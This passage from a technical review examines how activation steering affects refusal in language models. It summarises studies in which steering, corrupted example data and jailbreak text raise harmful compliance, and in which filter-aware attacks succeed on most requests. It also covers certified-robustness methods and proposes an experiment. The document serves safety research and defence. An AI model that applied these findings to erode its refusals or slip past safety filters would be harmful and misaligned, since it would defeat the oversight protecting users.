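If steering only shifted a prior, it would move the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behavior. For each question, they measured how much steering changed the log-odds of one answer against the other, which is the difference between the two answers' scores.

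Steering raised the average log-odds of the intended answer, but it lowered them on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst, and 50 percent is what a vector with no consistent effect would produce. A prior shift therefore predicts the average increase but not the decreases on individual questions.

One possible explanation is that a vector changes two things at once. For example, it might raise the log-odds of the intended persona by 1 and those of the word "Yes" by 2 on every question. The log-odds of the persona's answer would then rise by 3 when that answer is "Yes" and fall by 1 when it is "No". If the questions are split evenly between the two, half would move the wrong way even though the average shift is 1.

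Braun and colleagues found that the training examples can indicate whether a vector will work. When the activation differences from different pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations of the two kinds of examples were well separated along the vector. A developer can check both properties without steering the model.

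They also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. These performed about equally well on average, but the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behavior could be as low as 0.07. A survival radius estimated from one vector can therefore be too large. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.07 and shift S equally, some vector of the same length between them must shift S at least 37 percent more than either does. The radius is then at least 27 percent smaller than an estimate based on either vector alone.

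### Small changes to the wording

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether steering still works when words in a question are misspelled or replaced with synonyms. They steered five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters toward six traits, such as conscientiousness. They built the steering vectors using a difference of means, the main direction of variation, a probe, and a learned method that adapts to the input. A program then searched for small changes to each question that kept its meaning but made the steered model less likely to give the answer matching the trait.

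The search often succeeded. It worked on 90 percent of the questions for Qwen3-14B steered toward conscientiousness with a difference of means, and the average probability of the matching answer fell from 0.87 to 0.21. Final probabilities were similar across all settings, near or below 0.25, partly because the program stopped searching once the probability fell below 0.3.

These figures are weaker evidence about steering than they seem. The unsteered model already gave the matching answer with a probability of 0.81, so steering added only about 0.45 to the log-odds, while the new wording subtracted 3.2. Le and Le report the unsteered model's probabilities only for the original questions, so the new wording might have changed the unsteered model's answers just as much. In the 30-billion-parameter model, steering toward conscientiousness had almost no effect even before the wording changed.

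Another of their measures compares the steered and unsteered models on the same reworded question and records how often steering still pushes toward the intended answer. If steering only shifted the prior, adding a constant to the log-odds, rewording would not affect this figure. For conscientiousness in Qwen3-14B, it fell from 90 to 41 percent with a difference-of-means vector. The largest drop, for another trait and another kind of vector, was from 74 to 10 percent. The new wording therefore changed what the vector did. Ordinary typos would presumably do less damage than typos that a program chose for their effect.

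Le and Le also report that rewording weakened steering on up to 98 percent of questions. They count any reduction, however small, so rewording with no systematic effect would still count as weakening steering on about 50 percent of questions. The largest model's rates of 50 to 70 percent are therefore weak evidence of fragility.

Building vectors from reworded questions restored some of the effect in the medium and large models. But an automatic method for choosing the layer became unreliable, and its choice sometimes moved by more than ten layers. All of these tests used personality traits, so the size of the effect on refusal is unknown. Still, a researcher who measures a survival radius on carefully written prompts should remeasure S and its slope on messier ones.

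### Errors in the examples behind the vector

Developers often generate the training examples for a steering vector automatically, and some may be wrong. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted up to 40 percent of the example pairs for six behaviors, including power-seeking and resistance to correction. In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, steering held up fairly well until more than 10 to 20 percent of the pairs were corrupted.

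Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a share p of the pairs have their labels swapped. Those pairs contribute −v to the average instead of v, so the result is

(1 − p)·v − p·v = (1 − 2p)·v

Pairs replaced with random text contribute roughly nothing, so the result is (1 − p)·v. With 40 percent of the pairs corrupted, the vector keeps 20 percent of its length if the labels are swapped and 60 percent if the text is random. Its direction stays the same in both cases. Anderson and colleagues found that both kinds of error mainly shortened the vector, and that swapped labels shortened it more. A developer can undo most of the damage by increasing the steering magnitude.

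If steering shifts a prior, a vector that keeps 60 percent of its length should keep 60 percent of its effect. Swapping 20 percent of the labels shortens the vector by 40 percent, so it should reduce the shift by the same proportion. However, the study reports "very limited effects" from corruption of up to 20 percent. This may be because the researchers steered at the largest magnitude before performance stopped improving. The response is probably already levelling off there, so shortening the vector weakens the effect only slightly.

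Examples of a different behavior do more harm because they change the vector's direction. If that behavior has its own vector u, the average becomes (1 − p)·v + p·u, and the log-odds shift is the average of the two vectors' shifts, with the same weights. This is the same arithmetic as geometric contamination, with the unwanted behavior as the rival.

When the two behaviors pointed in roughly opposite directions, corruption weakened the intended one and strengthened the other. When they pointed in similar directions, the intended behavior changed little or sometimes improved, but the model still picked up some of the other behavior. A developer who tested only the intended behavior could therefore miss the problem. In some tests on the two larger models, however, the other behavior did not increase.

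A robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the center, removed most of the damage. When the bad pairs were random text, the results were as good as with clean data until more than 30 percent of the pairs were bad. The method was less reliable when the two behaviors overlapped, because it sometimes treated the good examples as the outliers. Most of the other robust averages the researchers tried were no better than an ordinary one.

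### When steering for another purpose weakens refusal

The safety audit by Li and colleagues covers the second group, in which the vector is unrelated to refusal. In their most extreme case, harmful compliance in Qwen 14B rose from 4 to 42 percent, but on plain harmful requests steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, steering raised compliance by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50.

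A given shift in the prior log-odds should change compliance more under attack, because a jailbreak moves requests from the flat part of the sigmoid curve to the steep part. Raising compliance from 4 to 42 percent takes a log-odds shift of 2.9. On requests that the model carries out 0.1 percent of the time, the same shift would raise compliance to only 1.7 percent.

It also predicts that refusal rates for harmless requests will shift in the same direction as those for harmful ones. In the Qwen models, a vector that weakened refusal of harmful requests also reduced mistaken refusals of harmless ones, and a vector that strengthened refusal increased them.

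Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. The amount of overlap predicted the effects well in five of the six models. To test this explanation, they removed each vector's component along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 15 to 25 percent in those five models, whereas it would have eliminated the change if S depended only on that direction. In Qwen 14B, the average change under one attack fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

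The overlap therefore predicts the effect better than it explains it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Some of the remaining effect may also come from the general disruption that even random vectors cause. By contrast, when Li and Kasneci removed a learned direction, most or all of the average increase disappeared, so their direction may be closer to the true gradient of S. A survival radius based only on the usual refusal direction would probably be too large.

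The audit also reports that the same overlap with the refusal direction has a greater effect in larger models. Under one attack, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to that direction raised harmful compliance by about 4 points per steering unit in Llama 7B and 19 in Qwen 32B. But cosine does not depend on vector length, so part of this difference may come from longer vectors in the larger models.

### A shrinking safety margin

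*Steering Externalities* examines steering for two ordinary goals: making a model more willing to answer, and making it reply in JSON, a standard data format. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering for the first goal brought little benefit, cutting refusals of harmless test prompts from 2 percent to zero, but it raised harmful compliance on plain requests from 2 to 38.5 percent. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61 to 74 percent and harmful compliance from 0 to 11.5 percent.

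The study explains this as a shrinking safety margin. It treats refusal as depending on whether a score passes a threshold. Adding the vector shifts that score, just as it shifts the log-odds in Bigelow and colleagues' account, though the study does not mention priors. As evidence, it shows that steering changes the probabilities of the first few tokens most, when the model either begins a refusal or does not. About 60 percent of the steered harmful prompts also fell on the harmless side of a two-dimensional map of the activations, but this percentage is only suggestive because such maps distort distances.

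The study also ran three automated jailbreak attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates, with the corresponding log-odds shifts in parentheses.

| Attack | No steering | Steering to answer more | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 10% | 20% (+0.8) | 14% (+0.4) |
| TAP | 20% | 34% (+0.7) | 26% (+0.3) |
| CoP | 77% | 95% (+1.7) | 89% (+0.9) |

A constant shift fits the results for the first two attacks well, because each vector changes the log-odds by nearly the same amount in both rows, although the percentage-point changes differ. The shifts under CoP are about twice as large, but the PAIR and TAP rates come from only 50 requests each, so the difference could be due to chance.

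Results on plain requests fit a constant shift less well. JSON steering raised harmful compliance from 0 to 11.5 percent on 400 requests, which implies a shift of roughly 2.8 or more, about three times the shift under CoP. Part of the gap may be because margins vary widely among requests under attack, which makes a shift look smaller when results are averaged. The JSON method also adjusts the length of the added vector to each activation, so there was little reason to expect a constant shift.

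In a preliminary test, the researchers included harmful prompts among the examples they used to build the vector. This reduced the harm and kept most of the benefit.

Steering can also have side effects on behaviors other than refusal. Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on 17 datasets and found the largest side effects in social behavior, such as flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation. Reasoning scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the side effects. Steering only on prompts that resemble the target usually reduced them, but it did not prevent the partial loss of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B described earlier.

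Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A prior shift is compatible with movement in either direction, because the sign of w·v can differ between models, but predicting the direction requires measuring that sign.

### Steering against over-refusal

Developers sometimes steer a model to stop it from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods for this purpose on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tuned the steering vectors so that the models would still refuse harmful requests, and four of the methods also included such refusals in their training examples.

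Most of the methods worked by the usual tests. The models answered more of the harmless requests, mostly kept their general abilities, and still refused most ordinary harmful requests. But when the researchers put jailbreak text in front of the harmful requests, all five methods made all four models less safe. The table shows the share of safe replies before and after steering with a difference of means.

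| Model | Ordinary harmful requests | Log-odds shift | With jailbreak text | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% → 93% | −0.9 | 55% → 27% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% → 87% | −1.0 | 92% → 77% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 86% | −0.2 | 60% → 44% | −0.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% → 96% | +0.7 | 60% → 44% | −0.6 |

A shift in the prior log-odds predicts this pattern well in the two Llama models. Steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety by 4 points on ordinary requests and 28 points under attack, but the log-odds shifts were similar. The vector was almost as damaging on ordinary requests, but the model had enough margin there that its safety score fell only slightly. Gemma does not fit, because its safety rose on ordinary requests and fell under attack, although the rise may be due to chance.

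Goyal and Daumé use activations to explain the losses. Jailbreak text moves harmful requests toward the region that harmless requests occupy, where the vector increases compliance. This is compatible with a constant shift, since a request closer to that region has a smaller S and therefore less margin to lose.

The steering was much less selective in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, it raised the log-odds of answering the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests by 0.8 and lowered the log-odds of a safe reply to ordinary harmful ones by about as much. It had made the model more willing to answer in general, even though the vector's training examples included refusals. In Qwen, the corresponding figures were 1.1 and 0.2, but the model still lost 16 points of safety under attack.

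## What does the prior analysis add to direct perturbation tests, and what does it miss?

A direct test disturbs a model's activations and records whether the model still refuses. The prior analysis measures how the safe log-odds S respond to small changes, then calculates how large a disturbance the model should tolerate while still refusing. In a third approach, certified robustness, researchers try to prove that no disturbance below a certain size can change the outcome.

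| | Prior analysis | Direct perturbation test | Certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Steering magnitude and number of hostile examples, within the range where the model works normally | Vectors added to the activations | Every perturbation up to a set size, covered by a proof |
| Average or worst case | Worst case, by calculation | Average for random noise; an attempt at the worst case for a deliberate search | Worst case |
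| Dependence on the input | S and its gradient differ between prompts | The result covers only the prompts tested | Each prompt needs its own certificate |
| Cost | Tens of thousands of short measurements for a full fit, or one gradient per prompt | One judged reply for each prompt, layer and perturbation | Up to hundreds of thousands of noisy runs per prompt, or a long calculation |
| What a good result proves | The behavior survives every perturbation shorter than r*, if S is linear | The behavior survived the perturbations tested | The certified output survives every perturbation up to the certified size |

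The compute requirements are hard to compare because the measurements differ. Bigelow and colleagues took 82,500 measurements per dataset, each needing only two token probabilities, whereas Gu and colleagues collected 43,200 replies that another model had to judge. Computing a gradient takes much less compute than either set of measurements, since it requires one forward and one backward pass through the model per prompt.

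### Breaking a behavior is easier than proving it safe

If a vector of length 3 makes a model comply with a harmful request, the survival radius for that request is at most 3, even if the theory predicts a larger one. If a search finds no such vector, the model may be robust or the search may be weak.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* how much the strength of the search matters. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct through the prompt, behind a filter that blocks unusual-looking text. An attack that ignored the filter while searching succeeded on 8 percent of harmful requests. One that targeted the model and the filter together succeeded on 88 percent, and on 99 percent with up to five times as many steps. A developer who tried only the weakest attack would have concluded that the system was safe on 92 percent of requests.

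A random search that finds no failures still supports a weaker claim about the share of directions that are safe. *Flat oceans* (2026) samples random directions of change to a network's weights and uses a statistical bound to find a distance at which no more than 10 percent of directions change the output noticeably. The same method would work for activations. If none of 29 random directions breaks a refusal at a given length, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of directions would.

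Testing random directions reveals almost nothing about the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10²⁵⁰ has even half its length along the most damaging direction, so no feasible random sample would include one.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, attribute the asymmetry to the logical form of the claims. A researcher needs only one example to show that some intervention works. In five models, they needed only 120 to 200 test requests to establish that removing a single direction stops refusal on more than 90 percent of harmful requests. Removing it reduced the refusal rate on 572 harmful requests from between 65 and 91 percent to at most 1.4 percent.

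Showing that no intervention works requires ruling out every candidate. He et al. did this for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Showing that no single head could carry a model's answer on a task took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Activation space has infinitely many directions, so they cannot all be tested individually. Proving that a behavior survives perturbation in every direction therefore requires an assumption or theorem about the untested ones.

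The prior analysis supplies such an assumption, which is that S is linear. Its gradient w then determines the effect of every direction, and S/‖w‖ is a lower limit on the length of any vector that breaks the behavior. Computing this limit requires the full gradient, because the slope along one steering vector gives only an upper limit. A single counterexample refutes the assumption for a given prompt, such as a vector of length 3 that breaks the refusal when S/‖w‖ is 5.

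### Certified robustness

The closest published match to the survival-radius formula comes from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails. The detector flags a text when w·h reaches a threshold b, where h is the activation at one layer and w has length 1. An unflagged text therefore stays unflagged under any perturbation shorter than b − w·h, which is the radius for that layer. When several layers vote and three votes are needed to flag a text, it is guaranteed to stay unflagged under any perturbation shorter than the third-smallest radius. For example, if the radii are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.0, the guarantee covers perturbations shorter than 1.1.

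The detector is linear by design, so this guarantee doesn't need to assume linearity. But it protects only harmless texts from false alarms, and it covers the detector's classification, not the model's behavior. Whether a model refuses depends on many nonlinear layers, so the same formula is only an approximation for refusal.

One way to handle nonlinear layers is to calculate a region that contains every activation a set of perturbations could produce. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to certify properties, such as which token an attention head attends to most, under small changes to the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens. These changes are only 3 to 7 percent as large as the change needed to turn one token into another. In a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 percent of cases, while a search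 for counterexamples found none in 91 percent. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the certificates are not pure proofs because they also rely on error estimates from sampling, with a safety factor added.

A simpler method multiplies the limits on how much each layer can stretch distances. The product grows quickly with the number of layers, which shrinks the guaranteed radius. If each of 20 layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5, the combined limit would be about 3,300. *BlockCert* (2025) uses limits of this kind to bound the error of simplified copies of a model's layers. It treats them partly as a modeling assumption and does not claim a formal guarantee for every input to a real language model.

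Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the layers at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed it for images in 2019. The developer runs the model many times with different random noise and takes the most common outcome. If a share p of the noisy runs end in refusal, the majority outcome is still refusal under any perturbation shorter than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* points out, this does not carry over directly to text, because nobody can add a small amount of noise to a word. Activations are continuous, so the formula would apply to them if the noise and the perturbation were each the same vector at every token.

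However, the certified radius would probably be tiny. If 99.9 percent of noisy runs end in refusal, the radius is 3.09σ. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise is typically 64σ long, about 21 times the radius. In the earlier illustrative example, activations had a length of 20 and the calculated radius was 7.7. Certifying that radius would take noise about eight times as long as the activation, which would almost certainly destroy the model's output. If the model could tolerate noise only a fifth as long as the activation, the certified radius would be 0.19 instead of 7.7, or 0.04 steering units instead of 1.53.

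The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. The developer needs about 3,000 noisy replies, all of them refusals, to be 95 percent confident that p is at least 0.999. Raising that bound to 0.99999 takes about 300,000 and extends the radius by only 38 percent. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which it describes as impractical for large models.

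The guarantee also covers only the majority vote over noisy runs, so the developer would have to deploy the model with that voting in place. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) tests a related method that needs less compute. It adds noise to the vectors for the prompt's tokens and combines the results as the model writes. This made jailbreaks less successful, but the evidence is experimental.

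Smoothing is more practical for safety detectors, which give a yes-or-no answer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certifies a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of about two token changes anywhere in the prompt. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average is about six token changes when the attacker can change only text added to the end. Neither figure can be converted into a length in activation space. For a steered refusal in a large model, certification is currently too compute-intensive or too conservative to replace the other two approaches.

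### What the prior analysis adds

The prior analysis puts internal disturbances and hostile prompts on the same scale. In the illustrative example with steering at m = −1,

S = 5.5 − 0.8√N − 1.5q

where N is the number of hostile examples and q is the size of the perturbation in steering units. Sixteen hostile examples lower S by 3.2, as much as a perturbation of 2.1 units. A noise test and a many-shot jailbreak test would give two separate results, with no way to convert one into the other.

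The common scale matters most when both pressures act together. The model withstands up to 47 examples with no perturbation, or 3.67 units of perturbation with no examples. But it fails under about half of each combined: 23 examples and 1.8 units bring S down to about −1, because the first half of the examples supplies about 70 percent of the evidence. Separate tests would miss this failure, and a combined test would find it only if the developer thought to run one.

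The calculation can also show tolerance shrinking before anything fails, because the log-odds shift before the behavior does. Suppose an update to the model lowers S from 7 to 5 on a set of harmful requests. The probability of an unsafe reply rises from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, so a test of 100 requests would probably find no failures before the update and have about an even chance of finding none after it. The survival radius, however, falls from 4.7 to 3.3 steering units.

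This lag also explains why a behavior that looks safe on short prompts can fail on long ones. A direct test on long prompts would reveal the failure, but not how close the shorter prompts had come to it.

### What it misses

A model with only a safe and an unsafe concept leaves out incoherent output. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added internal noise to Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. When asked how to make and sell an illegal drug, the model still refused at a moderate noise level, but its reasons no longer matched the request. At twice that level, it explained how to calculate the area of a circle. That reply is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance, and no value of S describes it. A direct test can count such replies as a third outcome.

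The analysis also covers only the unsafe concepts the researcher has listed. In the earlier example with two unsafe concepts, the safe probability was certain to stay above 0.5 for perturbations up to length 1.61. A third, unlisted concept might have odds of only 0.001 relative to the safe concept but a sensitivity of 5. It would appear in fewer than one reply in 1,000 without a perturbation, but a perturbation aimed at it would make it as probable as the safe concept at a length of ln(1000)/5 = 1.38, which is inside the supposedly safe range. Direct tests have an advantage here because a judge can recognize a harmful reply without knowing which concept produced it.

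**Errors specific to one prompt** are harder to avoid. A curve fitted to averages cannot reveal them, and even a separate gradient for each prompt gives an accurate radius only if the response stays linear up to the tipping point. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed steering strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. It tries to predict from the model's internal activations whether steering will succeed, before the model finishes its reply. A similar predictor might identify prompts on which the calculated radius is unreliable.

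A survival radius may not hold for another version of the model either, even if its behavior looks the same. He et al. studied ten training runs of a small language model that differed only in their random seed. On a task of working out which person a sentence referred to, all ten were 91 to 99 percent accurate. In two runs, a single attention head could carry the answer, while in another the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. Within one run, accuracy stayed above 94 percent while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93 to 29 percent. The study did not measure survival radii, but its results suggest that an unchanged refusal rate is weak evidence of an unchanged radius.

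*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) similarly concludes that the usable range of steering strengths depends on the behavior, the direction, the layer and the model, and on how much loss of ability the developer will accept. A developer therefore has to measure this range after choosing the intervention.

### Could a developer rely on direct tests alone?

A direct test is often enough for a known disturbance. A developer who plans to round a model's activations to 8 bits can round them and count the harmful replies. The test needs no theory of beliefs, and it automatically includes the effects of incoherent output and unknown concepts. The prior analysis would need checking against such a test anyway, so it may seem to add work without adding confidence.

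Small disturbances may also fail to predict large ones. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model switches tasks. Vectors as long as the natural change had almost no effect. Those that worked were 77 times as long in one model, where they produced 54 percent of the reference effect, and 26 times as long in another, where they produced 82 percent.

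The response could still be linear, because a straight line through those results would also give an effect near zero at the natural length, only 0.7 or 3.2 percent. But a researcher who fitted a slope at that length would be extrapolating a very small effect 26-fold or more, so a slight error could make the predicted radius badly wrong.

The basins that Finlayson and colleagues found are a more fundamental reason for doubt. Barriers separate these basins where the model's layers pull nearby activations apart. In an English-to-Chinese test, they adjusted the steering strength for each activation so that it landed in the basin for Chinese, and the model produced 19 percent fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength. For refusal, S might barely change until the activation nears a barrier and then fall suddenly, in which case small perturbations would not reveal the coming drop.

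The best argument for the prior analysis is that direct tests cannot cover every case. Ten kinds of disturbance, 32 layers and six prompt lengths give 1,920 cases. Testing 300 requests on each would take 576,000 replies, and would still leave out combinations of disturbances. A developer can use a rough estimate of S and its gradient to find the cases with the smallest margins and test those first. This works even if the predicted radii are inexact, as long as small ones tend to identify fragile cases. It does not answer the objection about barriers, which only an experiment can settle.

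### A decisive test

The existing evidence for the prior model comes mostly from interpolation. Bigelow and colleagues predicted behavior at steering magnitudes they had left out of the fit, but most of these lay between fitted magnitudes, and all were along the same steering vector. A survival radius is a prediction about larger perturbations in other directions. The following experiment would test that prediction on a model whose refusal depends on steering.

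1. **Fit on small perturbations.** The researcher chooses a layer and a refusal vector, and confirms that the model often complies without steering. They collect harmful requests with different numbers of hostile examples and set half of the requests aside. On the other half, they apply only perturbations that lower S by less than a third of its starting value, and use the results to choose a way of measuring S and a correction for any curvature.

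2. **Predict the flip.** For each request set aside, they measure S and its gradient w without a perturbation. Along a direction u of length 1, the refusal should break at a length of S/(−w·u), provided that w·u is negative. A direction 60 degrees from the most damaging one should therefore take twice as long a vector. The directions should include personality vectors and random vectors that played no part in the fit, as well as the most damaging direction.

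3. **Register the predictions.** The researcher publishes the predicted lengths and the criteria for failure before applying any large perturbation. He and colleagues did something similar for 223 claims about models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, registering each claim together with the number of interventions they expected it to need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and the number needed fell within the registered 80 percent interval for 89 percent of those.

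4. **Perturb the model.** The researcher increases the length in small steps and classifies full replies as refusals, harmful compliance or incoherent text. A separate search recalculates the gradient after each step and looks for a vector shorter than r* that breaks the refusal.

5. **Run controls.** They repeat the test with random vectors of the same length and with each vector reversed, and score refusals in two ways.

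*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows why the controls matter. It steered Llama 3.2 3B on 12 questions about events after the model's training data ended, all of which the model had answered wrongly. According to a judge model, refusals rose from zero to 83 percent of replies with strong steering in one direction and to 75 percent in the other. In both cases, the share of replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 100 percent to zero. The two scoring methods therefore gave opposite results, and the size of the vector changed the replies largely regardless of its direction.

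Early failures would be the most serious evidence against the method. Suppose the researcher counts a failure as early if the refusal breaks at less than 80 percent of the predicted length, and rejects the method if this happens on more than 10 percent of requests. According to He and colleagues, the number of trials needed to confirm such a claim is on average at least

ln(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted chance of error and D measures how much each trial distinguishes the true rate from the limit. If the true rate of early failure is 5 percent, confirming that it is below 10 percent with α = 0.05 takes at least 180 requests. If the true rate is 9 percent, it takes about 5,200. A few hundred requests would be enough if the method works well, but not if it only just meets the standard.

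The method would also fail if its predictions held for the original steering vector but not for new directions, because the researcher would then have a useful curve for one vector but no survival radius. If reversed vectors broke refusal as often as the originals, the formula would be wrong about direction, even if it predicted lengths well. If S alone ranked the requests by fragility as well as S/‖w‖ did, measuring the gradient would add nothing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used 500 prompts with eight replies each in a comparable test of reward models.

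If most replies became incoherent before the predicted length, the experiment could not test whether the formula was right about refusal, and the radius would have little practical use for that model. It would be less worrying if refusal consistently survived twice the predicted length. The linear formula would be wrong, but the radius could still serve as a cautious lower limit, although a developer relying on it would add safeguards the model did not need.
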